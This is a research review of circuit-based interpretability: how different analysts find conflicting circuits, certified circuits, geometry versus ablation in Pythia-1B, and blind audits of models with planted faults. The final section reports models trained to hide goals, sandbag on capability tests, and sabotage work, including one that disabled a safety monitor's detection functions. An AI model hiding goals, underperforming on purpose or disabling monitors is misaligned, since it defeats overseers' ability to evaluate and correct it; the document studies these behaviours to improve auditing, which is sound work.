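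The researchers tested every circuit, deleting the rest of the network each time, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 45,543 readings that fitted the neurons' activity, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. A match counted as perfect only if interfering with those neurons always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on this kind of intervention test doesn't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits.

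Most of these explanations conflict, because they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. Williams and colleagues defend a pluralism in which analysts describe a network at different levels. These conflicts go beyond that, because Méloux and colleagues held the behaviour and the level of description fixed.

Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

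XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise, so the data can rule out very few explanations. An explanation of how a language model handles thousands of sentences has many more chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models are very different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They add that having several explanations may be harmless if people only want to predict or control the network. This is less reassuring in a safety case, because two explanations may give the same predictions for every tested input but different predictions for a new one.

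### Two circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections and found a second. Each circuit produced the right name every time with everything outside it set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections but shared only 96.

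Researchers usually measure overlap by dividing the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either circuit, which here gives 96 ÷ 2,351, or 4.1%. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 connections, about half as many as these two did. Chen and colleagues found overlaps between 5% and 11% on the other benchmarks they tried.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful. The idea, in simplified form, is this:

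1. Treat the model's evidence for the right answer as a sum, with one contribution from each connection.
2. Each extra connection doubles the number of possible circuits. Thirty connections already allow about a billion.
3. Suppose the totals all lie between 0 and 100, and differences smaller than 0.01 don't matter. There are then only about 10,000 distinguishable totals, so a great many circuits must have practically the same one.
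4. The model gives the right answer whenever the total is high enough, so circuits with nearly equal totals give the same answer.

The first step is the most doubtful because attention heads respond to the output of earlier components, so deleting one connection can change what another contributes. Treating the contributions as a simple sum is more reasonable for small changes than for deleting 96% of a network's connections. The proof also covers only what a circuit can do on the task's inputs. It doesn't show that the intact model relies on every such circuit, or that two of them would still agree on unusual prompts. Drori's pronoun circuits, for example, reproduced the model's answers by following a different rule.

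Some of Chen and colleagues' own results suggest that their circuits do have something important in common. Twenty searches produced circuits that together used 7,382 different connections, only 11 of which appeared in every circuit. But those 11 alone produced the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them alone, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, produced it 86.7% of the time.

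Chen and colleagues emphasise that none of the three is essential, since the full model stayed more than 99% accurate when any one was removed. But removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%. When they banned all three from the search, they could find good circuits only by splitting the task in two according to the order of the names. They make a strong case against a single complete circuit but a much weaker one against a common core.

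### What two analysts would tell a regulator

Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for circuits that differ, whereas Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much circuits differ when analysts make different reasonable choices. Mahale's study is set in the context of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the duties for high-risk systems now start in two stages, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If a provider based its documentation of the system's logic on a circuit, a second analyst should be able to reach a compatible statement.

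Mahale used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- how to score the connections
- how to ablate them
- which contrasting prompts to use
- how to measure the model's performance
- how strict a threshold to set when choosing the circuit's size
- how to word the prompts
- which seed to use, which here determined the sample of prompts.

Every option came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. The plan had 18,480 combinations of these options. One scoring method crashed every time, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

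A fixed program classified each circuit by where the behaviour mainly takes place (early, middle or late layers) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed), which gives nine possible claims. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", made up 41.1% of the total, and "late layers, sparse" came second with 28.5%. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of the same model.

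Mahale calls the share of pairs that disagree the flip rate. Suppose five analysts study a model, and three say "early" while two say "late". There are ten possible pairs of analysts. Three pairs agree on "early" and one agrees on "late", so six disagree and the flip rate is 60%. In general,

flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ *N*(*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of analysts, *n* is the number who give a particular statement, and Σ means adding up over all the statements. In the example, this is 1 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4), or 0.6.

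The flip rate for the 7,561 claims was 73.2%, compared with a possible maximum of 88.9% for nine statements. Vaguer statements reduced disagreement, but not enough, since 39.5% of pairs still disagreed in the simplest version, which allowed only two statements.

The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4%, about the same as the two circuits that Chen and colleagues had deliberately made to differ. The choice of performance measure affected the statements most, but the flip rate would still have been 59.4% if every analyst had used the same measure. Fixing any other single choice lowered the flip rate by at most about three percentage points, and fixing the seed made almost no difference.

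Part of the disagreement arose because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and size was part of the statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, against 42.3% for random circuits. This fairer comparison shows that the searches find real information about the network, although more than a quarter of pairs still disagreed.

When circuits of all sizes were pooled, the discovered ones looked less consistent than random ones, at 73.2% against 67.7%. Mahale explains that this was misleading because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component, so it always leads to the same statement.

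### A test for filing a circuit

Mahale proposes a rule for when a circuit-based claim is stable enough to file. The provider lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. The provider then runs every combination of settings and calculates the share that produces the most common statement. That share must be at least 80% for a tolerance of 20%, and at least 95% for a tolerance of 5%. The indirect-object claims reached 41.1%, so they fail at any tolerance a regulator is likely to accept.

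An advantage of the rule is that regulators don't have to decide which settings are correct. But a meaningless statement could pass. In Mahale's data, all circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, and so did all random circuits of that size. A provider who could justify listing only large circuits would get a perfect score without having learned anything about the model. The rule would be better if it also required providers to beat random circuits of the same size.

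The 41.1% figure also depends on the threshold, which rejected almost no circuits under one performance measure and between 63% and 78% under the other three. As a result, the first measure supplied more than half of the claims. Mahale reports this, and says that the study covers one model and one task and shows nothing about larger models. A replication on Pythia-160m was ready in August 2026, but Mahale had not yet run it.

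### Many circuits, one mechanism

Analysts could disagree about the connections and still be describing the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the kind of copying task that induction heads perform. The input is five random words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model has to predict the sixth. The researchers changed only how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

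The circuits looked specialised. Those for rare words were larger in most of the models, and circuits for words of similar frequency overlapped slightly more than others. In the largest model, even two circuits for the same kind of word overlapped by 38.5% on average.

But the circuits worked almost equally well for all kinds of word. Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in every group's circuits, then added those found only for one frequency group. Accuracy on the other groups rose 81–97% as much as accuracy on that group. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by at least three of the five groups (four frequency groups and a mixed one) recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance. Many of the previous-token and induction heads were in the part shared by all five groups. Makou and colleagues call the apparent division of labour "phantom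 specialization".

They also checked that their methods could detect real specialisation. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, either copying from the text or using a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six models, ablation had already shown that the two rules depended on different components. The circuits for different rules overlapped by only 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This makes the main result much more convincing, because it shows that the tests could have come out differently.

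Researchers often test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of every component in it, including connections that the search did not select. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, testing the part common to all five groups in this way raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points. Reviewers should therefore ask which connections the developer kept during the test.

### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

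To test whether the disagreeing circuits all carry out the same mechanism, Mahale checked which examples each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed about 60% of the time on average, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 90% of examples and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they instead agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another got right.

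This shows that the circuits are not interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms. About a third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two names. Circuits with chance accuracy will succeed on different examples. Kappa stayed low for larger and more accurate circuits too, but their mistakes may come from whatever the search happened to leave out, even if the main mechanism is the same.

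The circuits found by Makou and colleagues may also have a low kappa, despite strong evidence of a common mechanism. In the four larger models, their circuits were right on 88–96% of examples on average, and pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93%. If the circuits' mistakes were unrelated, pairs would agree on roughly 79–92%.

The two studies also varied different things, so both results can be true. Makou and colleagues used one search method with fixed settings for each model and changed the words, whereas Mahale changed the method and kept many circuits that performed badly. In a safety case, an analyst might reasonably claim that a model copies text with induction heads, because that claim depends only on the common core. It would be risky to claim that a particular circuit predicts where the model will fail, since another analyst's circuit might fail on different inputs.

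### Swapping groups of neurons

Developers and researchers often support an explanation of a model's behavior by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar. When the company removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied how much such a demonstration proves, using smaller models and different neurons.

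One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the activity recorded when the model was asked only for the main character. Across three models and a set of similar questions, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba, in this example) in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activity of random neurons never did.

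Twelve neurons form 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model was relatively unsure of its original answer, but in only 4 of 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between these two groups after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. Neurons outside the 12 may also form subsets that change the answer.

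Another experiment exposed a weakness in the usual comparison with random neurons. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activity with activity from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign that they carried information about the particular country.

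A developer who relied on the usual check could wrongly report finding where the model stores a fact. Yavuz recommends also replacing the neurons' activity with activity from similar questions, which takes little extra work. The experiments were small, with at most 11 of the two-step questions per model, but the capital-city result is still enough to show that a group of neurons can pass the random check for the wrong reason.

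### A guarantee against small changes in the examples

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for making circuits more stable. It runs an existing search many times, each time on a random selection of the examples, and keeps only the components or connections that the search selects nearly every time. It treats those selected only some of the time as undecided and leaves them out of the circuit.

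The result comes with a mathematical guarantee. If someone adds, removes or replaces up to *r* examples and repeats the procedure, every firm decision to include or exclude something will stay the same, with 99.9% confidence. The value of *r* depends on the settings:

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) ÷ log *p*, rounded down

Here *p* is the probability of deleting each example, and *τ* is the share of runs that must agree. In the main experiments on image classifiers, *p* was 0.6 and *τ* was 0.95, so the guarantee covered a change to one example (*r* = 1). Covering more changes requires deleting more of the data. With the same *τ*, covering 59 changes means deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

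In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the indirect-object task had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one and was equally accurate. On a harder version of the task with unfamiliar prompts, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the ordinary one.

The results for images look more impressive but are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time, while certified circuits were right 94% of the time. The researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own category, so a crocodile circuit that called everything a crocodile would have had a perfect score. Also, a circuit that correctly classifies photographs the model nearly always gets wrong does not faithfully represent the model's behaviour.

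Anani and colleagues guarantee stability only against changes to the examples, with the search method held fixed. An analyst who chose a different search method, ablation method or performance measure could get a different certified circuit. In Mahale's study, changing the performance measure affected the statements a great deal, while changing the sample of prompts hardly affected them. The guarantee therefore covers one of the smaller causes of disagreement in that study, though the choice of examples may matter more for exactly which connections a search selects.

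A stable circuit can also be wrong. In Drori's pronoun examples, the two people always had opposite genders. Deleting some of the sentences at random would not change that, so a circuit that followed the wrong rule could still earn a certificate. Similarly, the model may use a component that the search consistently leaves out. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete explanations.

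### Shared standards for checking circuits

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field needs common standards for checking results. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different for a direct comparison. A regulator who read only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to suspect that its explanation was only partly right.

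One proposal is a public website where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that are too small for a paper. Good practices, such as testing a method on a random network or trying several sets of prompts, would gradually become written guidelines. The site would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the site would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them.

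The last idea would be particularly useful for safety cases, because a developer may rely on a circuit long after other researchers have found a fault in the method. But the website has no users yet, and many researchers have little reason to spend time checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues hope public profiles and credit for small contributions will help.

They want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements and leave researchers free to experiment. That is sensible for research, but Mahale's results suggest that light rules would leave a lot of disagreement, since even a universal performance measure would have left the flip rate at 59.4%. Stricter rules would produce more agreement, but if they required a flawed method, analysts could all arrive at the same wrong circuit.

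## Comparing the two methods on one model

Developmental research measures the shape of the loss around a network's weights. This measurement doesn't depend on intervention, so it might catch a mistake that every circuit analyst shares. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues guessed that the sudden formation of induction heads must correspond to some very large feature of this shape, but they did not measure it. Ji and colleagues used interventions to find a circuit in Pythia-1B, measured the shape of the loss around all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, and checked whether the results matched.

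### Why the results should match

If much of a model's output depends on a component, then removing the component should change the predictions a lot, and so should small changes to its weights. An example adapted from Ji and colleagues shows the connection. Suppose a component has a single weight *w*, currently equal to 1, and the model's output is *s* × *w* plus random noise of a fixed size. Changing the weight alters the predictions by

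½*s*²(*w* − 1)²

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of predictions are, and is zero when they are identical. Ablating the component sets *w* to zero, which produces a KL divergence of ½*s*². The curvature at *w* = 1, which measures how sharply the divergence rises as the weight moves away from 1, is *s*².

| *s* | Curvature | Cost of ablation | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
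| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | ½ |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | ½ |

Curvature and the drop in performance from ablation increase together. The local learning coefficient stays the same because it depends on how many directions the data constrain, not how strongly the data constrain them.

An attention head in Pythia-1B has about two million weights and an MLP has about 34 million. The Fisher trace adds up the curvature over all of a component's weights. It is large when small random changes to those weights strongly affect the predictions.

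### The bracket circuit

To test the connection, Ji and colleagues needed a mechanism they could identify without using geometry, so they chose a task in which the model reads nested brackets of four types and must predict the right closing bracket. After "( [", for example, the next bracket to close is the square one. The standard solution is to keep a stack, a list of the brackets still open with the most recent on top. Because the text determines the correct stack at every point, the researchers could check whether the model represents it.

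Pythia-1B was only moderately good at predicting the right closing bracket, succeeding 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were new opening brackets, which the rules usually allow at that point. When the researchers considered only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

The researchers ablated components and restored them until the model recovered 80% of its original score, then ran further tests to identify what each one did. The resulting circuit has 26 components. Nine encode the current bracket, eight update the stack, five read the type of bracket to close, one converts that type into a closing bracket, and three adjust the final prediction.

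The evidence for the stack is strong. When the researchers removed the directions that represent the stack from the outputs of the eight components that update it, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 60%. The account is still incomplete, because keeping only the directions they identified preserved 76% of the model's score.

### How well the results matched

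Ranking the 144 components by geometry and by ablation gave fairly similar orders at the final checkpoint, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The correlation was 0.51 among the attention heads alone and 0.80 among the MLPs alone, so the size difference between MLPs and heads doesn't fully explain it. The geometric measure was an estimate of the local learning coefficient. At the chosen settings, it ranked components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a correlation of 0.997, so it added almost nothing to that simpler measure of curvature.

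Ji and colleagues then asked whether a component's geometry and its causal effect changed at the same time during training. They compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation between the Fisher trace and the effect of ablation had a median of 0.51 and was positive for 97% of components. A second set of bracket strings gave similar results.

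However, much of this agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model. When the researchers compared each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation effect across all components, instead of with its own, the correlation was still 0.50. They also tried two other geometric measures:

| Measure | Correlation with own ablation effect | With the median effect of all components | With own effect, 26 circuit components only |
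|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The second measure shows how much the predictions change when the component's whole output becomes slightly stronger or weaker. It matches ablation extremely well and is specific to the component. But ablation also scales the output, all the way to zero, so this measure is close to a very small ablation. The match is therefore weaker support for the circuit than agreement from a more independent method would be. It is still useful, because with this measure an analyst doesn't have to choose a substitute for the missing output.

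The third measure is conceptually closest to the local learning coefficient. It tracks the ablation effects of ordinary components but barely tracks those of the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows stronger along directions that the data had already constrained. In the one-weight example, raising *s* from 1 to 3 likewise makes the component matter nine times as much without changing the number of constrained directions.

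A component's Fisher trace can also change because other parts of the network change. For a subset of components and checkpoints, Ji and colleagues mixed weights from earlier and later checkpoints to see which weights caused the change. Only about a fifth of it came from the component's own weights. The rest came from the layers that supply its input and those that use its output.

### Ordinary text and the choice of units

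The agreement was much weaker on brackets in natural text. At the final checkpoint, the correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.64 on the artificial strings, and among attention heads it was slightly negative. The natural-text test had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the researchers had not used natural text to identify the circuit. The components may also play different roles in natural text.

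Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers replaced the outputs of all eight first-layer heads with their averages at each position in the text. The model's score fell by 4% on artificial brackets and by 13% on natural ones. The heads' contribution depended more on the particular words in natural text than in the artificial strings, where the heads mostly supplied a constant signal.

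The correlations also depend on how the analyst measures a change in the weights. For the main results, Ji and colleagues scaled each change to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. When they changed every weight by the same absolute amount, the correlation rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. Neither choice is obviously right, and the second also altered the overall size of the changes, so a reviewer should be wary of a single correlation.

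### Heads that cover for one another

Results for the eight first-layer heads show a weakness that ablation and geometry share. At training step 32,000, removing each head on its own changed the model's score by amounts that added up to a drop of only 0.08. Some removals raised the score and others lowered it, but even the absolute changes added up to only 0.46. Removing all eight heads together lowered the score by 2.80, out of 3.55.

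Measuring the geometry of one component at a time can miss a shared role in the same way. In another example from Ji and colleagues, a model's output is *a* + *b* − *ab*, and the weights *a* and *b* are both 1, so the output is 1. Changing *a* alone leaves the output at 1, so the curvature for *a* is zero and ablating *a* has no effect. The same is true of *b*. But if both weights become zero, the output falls to zero.

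In Pythia-1B, changes in the sum of the eight heads' Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects, measured by KL divergence. They correlated at 0.03 with changes in the heads' joint effect, measured by the model's score. When both effects are measured by the score, the gap shrinks to 0.22 versus 0.03, with overlapping margins of error. The Fisher traces clearly did not track the joint effect, but they may not have tracked the separate effects much better.

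Ji and colleagues also measured the geometry of all eight heads together. At the end of training, the joint estimate was 5.8% lower than the sum of the separate estimates, as their theory predicts for components that constrain some of the same directions. But at step 32,000, when the heads compensated for one another far more, the gap was only about 2%. Components can therefore share a role even when the gap is small.

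Testing components in pairs helps a little. For pairs of circuit components, a geometric measure of interaction correlated at 0.14 to 0.16 with the extra effect of removing both, compared with about 0.05 for other pairs. Testing every group quickly becomes impossible as groups get larger. There are nearly four trillion ways to choose eight components from 144, so an analyst needs some other reason to suspect a particular group.

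*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that patching a component can change a decision even when ablating any single component does not. Suppose a model answers "no" when a total score is negative, and two components each contribute −1, for a total of −2. Removing either one leaves −1, so the answer is still "no". But if the first component contributes +4 on a different prompt, patching in that value gives a total of +3 and changes the answer to "yes". Patching has a larger effect here because it changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts, which is 5, while ablation only removes its contribution to the current prompt, which changes the score by 1.

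### When the sampler wanders too far

Researchers normally estimate local learning coefficients with a sampler that gives meaningful results only if the weights it samples stay close enough to the trained ones for the model to behave in much the same way. Ji and colleagues found that the sampled weights in Pythia-1B did not stay close enough.

With the researchers' settings for a first survey of the model, the sampler typically moved weights by almost five times their usual size. When it varied the whole final model, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing at random among all 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampler's results described a model that had lost nearly all its ability. The random noise in each step was about 100,000 times as strong as the pull of the loss.

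The standard settings from a public software library also moved the weights too far. With small steps, the sampler usually found weights that did better than the trained ones on the test strings. This made most of the estimates negative, which a true local learning coefficient can't be. A much stronger penalty for leaving the starting point kept the weights close, but then the loss had almost no influence on where the sampler went.

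Ji and colleagues calculated curvature directly for their main results instead of using this sampler. They also checked that their random changes to the weights left the model's predictions, loss and accuracy almost the same. The sampler's fault therefore doesn't affect their comparison of geometry with ablation.

Susceptibility maps use the same kind of sampler, but Ji and colleagues did not repeat the mapping studies. The maps of the three-million-weight model recovered known induction heads, which would be unlikely if the samples were mostly noise. The problem is more worrying for larger models, and it makes poor sampling a more plausible reason why Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters in them. Anyone who submits a map as evidence could address this by reporting how far the sampler moved the weights and how much the predictions changed.

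### Earlier comparisons on a small model

Researchers had already applied both methods to the three-million-weight transformer. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the coefficient of each of the model's sixteen heads throughout training and grouped the curves by shape. They had identified types of head such as induction heads, previous-token heads and heads that memorise common phrases by other means, and the groups matched these types.

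The heads that memorised many phrases tended to have high coefficients, while those that followed simple rules, such as induction, had lower ones. This fits the result from Pythia-1B. The coefficient is a better guide to the complexity of what a head has learned than to how much the head matters, so a low coefficient isn't a good reason to dismiss a component.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues also used geometry to find a new role for some heads. Partway through training, several first-layer heads seemed to lose information about simple phrases. The researchers suspected that these heads had started to support heads in the second layer, and tested this on a second-layer head that matches brackets. Disrupting what the first-layer heads passed to it made the model worse at nested brackets, from about the point in training that the geometry had suggested. By the end of training, the disruption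 had little effect on brackets that were not nested. Using geometry to form a hypothesis and an intervention to test it is more promising than expecting the two methods to rank every component alike.

The two methods sometimes give different results, even in this small model. Baker and colleagues give an example from a legal text in which repeated phrases stand out clearly in one head's susceptibilities, but no such pattern appears when they ablate the head.

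### Geometry as an early sign

Developers would benefit from a measurement that warned them when a dangerous mechanism began to form. The Pythia-1B study gives only limited support for using geometry as such a warning. Ji and colleagues tested whether geometry and causal effects changed over the same interval, not whether the geometry changed first. The timing for the eight first-layer heads was discouraging, since their combined Fisher trace was lowest at step 6,000 and their joint effect on the task peaked at step 15,000.

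A rise in one component's Fisher trace would also be hard to interpret, because it could reflect a change in the whole model or in the layers before or after the component. The trace fell by a median factor of more than nine during training before rising again, so it doesn't simply grow as a skill develops.

A more basic obstacle is that the researchers measured the geometry on bracket strings. A developer applying the same method to a dangerous behaviour would need examples of that behaviour, and could then test the model on them directly or ablate its components with much less computing. Geometry may still help developers choose which components to examine, especially if researchers can show that it works on broad samples of text.

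A study of one artificial task can't show whether other mechanisms would give a clearer signal. Pythia-1B learns to match brackets gradually and never masters it, so the study doesn't test Olsson and colleagues' guess about mechanisms that form abruptly. It also covers only one training run. A better test would follow several known mechanisms, some gradual and some sudden, through several runs, and check whether the geometry changed before the behaviour did. Bracket matching was convenient because researchers already knew its solution. For deception or sabotage, they have no comparable solution to check their measurements against unless they deliberately train the behaviour into a model.

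## Blind audits of models with planted faults

Researchers have trained deception and sabotage into models to test whether other people can find these faults. In a blind audit, one team prepares the models and another investigates them without knowing what is wrong. In the better-designed audits, the investigators don't even know whether anything is wrong.

Because the first team knows which models are faulty, it can calculate a detection rate (the share of faulty models that the auditors find) and a false-alarm rate (the share of sound models that they wrongly flag). The detection rate means little on its own, since an auditor who flagged every model would score 100%. The studies of circuits and maps described so far report neither rate.

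### The search for a hidden goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports the best-known blind audit, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They gave a language model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The model's hidden goal was to exploit these supposed preferences, and the researchers trained it not to reveal them.

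Three of the four teams found the goal. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. To examine the model's internals, the teams mainly used a sparse autoencoder to look for suspicious features. They also searched the training data and tried unusual prompts, such as asking the model to write the user's next message. Since every successful team had both the weights and the data, the result shows that access helps, but not how much looking inside the network contributed.

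Later work suggests that auditors can learn a good deal about this model from its outputs if they have a clean copy to compare it with. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the word probabilities of an openly released replica with those of the original model and found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

Marks and colleagues audited only models with planted faults, so they did not measure a false-alarm rate. Two other studies show why one is needed. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a Llama model with no planted goal gave false confessions on 4 of 22 audit questions and even agreed that it had a hidden objective. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an automated blind auditor on a similar model with no hidden quirk. The auditor correctly concluded this only 49% of the time under one prompt and 53% under another. When it was wrong, it usually reported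 a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model.

### Audits that include sound models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, included a check for false alarms in its test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models. Two sandbagged, meaning that they deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The other three were sound, though two of them had odd but harmless habits.

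The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes. A probe is a simple classifier that classifies a network's internal activity, here to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. The auditors caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three sound models. They said they were confident that Cedar, the sandbagger they had missed, was the only model fit for release.

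The auditors were most suspicious of Yew, which they thought was 95% likely to be sandbagging. Yew was a copy of a small model they already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. They had expected a larger model to be more capable, so they read its ordinary mistakes as deliberate. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated such figures, because the rules counted a catch only if the auditors were at least 90% confident.

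The probes had flagged Cedar, whose deception scores were high on many tasks. No other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, which one sound model used constantly, and they didn't work on the second sandbagger. The auditors reasonably put little trust in them because they couldn't tell beforehand which readings to believe. An internal tool can therefore give the right answer without improving the auditors' verdict.

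In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also retrain the models. They trained each model they had time for on a single correct solution and checked whether its scores jumped. This exposed Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one sound model. The auditors had no time to try the method on the task where the other sandbagger underperformed, and they withdrew their correct verdict on that model. They had still caught only one of the two sandbaggers, with two false alarms out of three. One sound model improved by 10 percentage points on a hard science test after retraining, so this behavioural test can also produce false alarms.

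The researchers tried feature readings only after they had learned which models were sandbagging. The sandbagging models had active features for hedging and programming errors, which looked promising. But in the original Llama model, the most active feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging, and the researchers remain divided on whether feature readings would have helped.

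Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two sound models in the audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher used the results to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The audit examined only the models' behaviour, without using circuits, probes or feature readings.

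However, these saboteurs had not been trained to hide their sabotage, and some of their actions were blatant. One model's fix for a crashing safety monitor was to make its detection functions return nothing. Even so, the agent's summaries and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two, but lost it by averaging over thousands of conversations. The researcher recovered that evidence by reading the worst conversations.

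The difference between the two results is probably due more to how hard the faults were to find than to the auditors' methods. Both tests are also very small. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs on average would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty.

### Internal tools compared with conversation

Automated auditors make larger comparisons possible. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

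The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tools, which were also behavioural, used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

None of the five internal tools was a circuit. One read features with a sparse autoencoder. The logit lens and an activation oracle translated internal activity into words. The logit lens shows which words are already most likely at a middle layer, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. The other two tools used steering, which pushes the activity in a chosen direction to see how the answers change.

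These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group of models that was easiest to audit. They made little difference in a second group, and lowered success by nearly four percentage points in the two groups trained most strongly against confessing. Steering towards honesty was the worst tool overall, with a success rate of 22.3%, partly because it led models to confess to faults they did not have.

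Feature readings did help in some cases. In one version of a model with a planted bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with features, which drew its attention to regulation as a topic. It succeeded more often with activation oracles (14 runs) and with the best behavioural tools (15 runs). In another model, which praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it, no internal tool helped, but prompting the model to write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in nearly every run.

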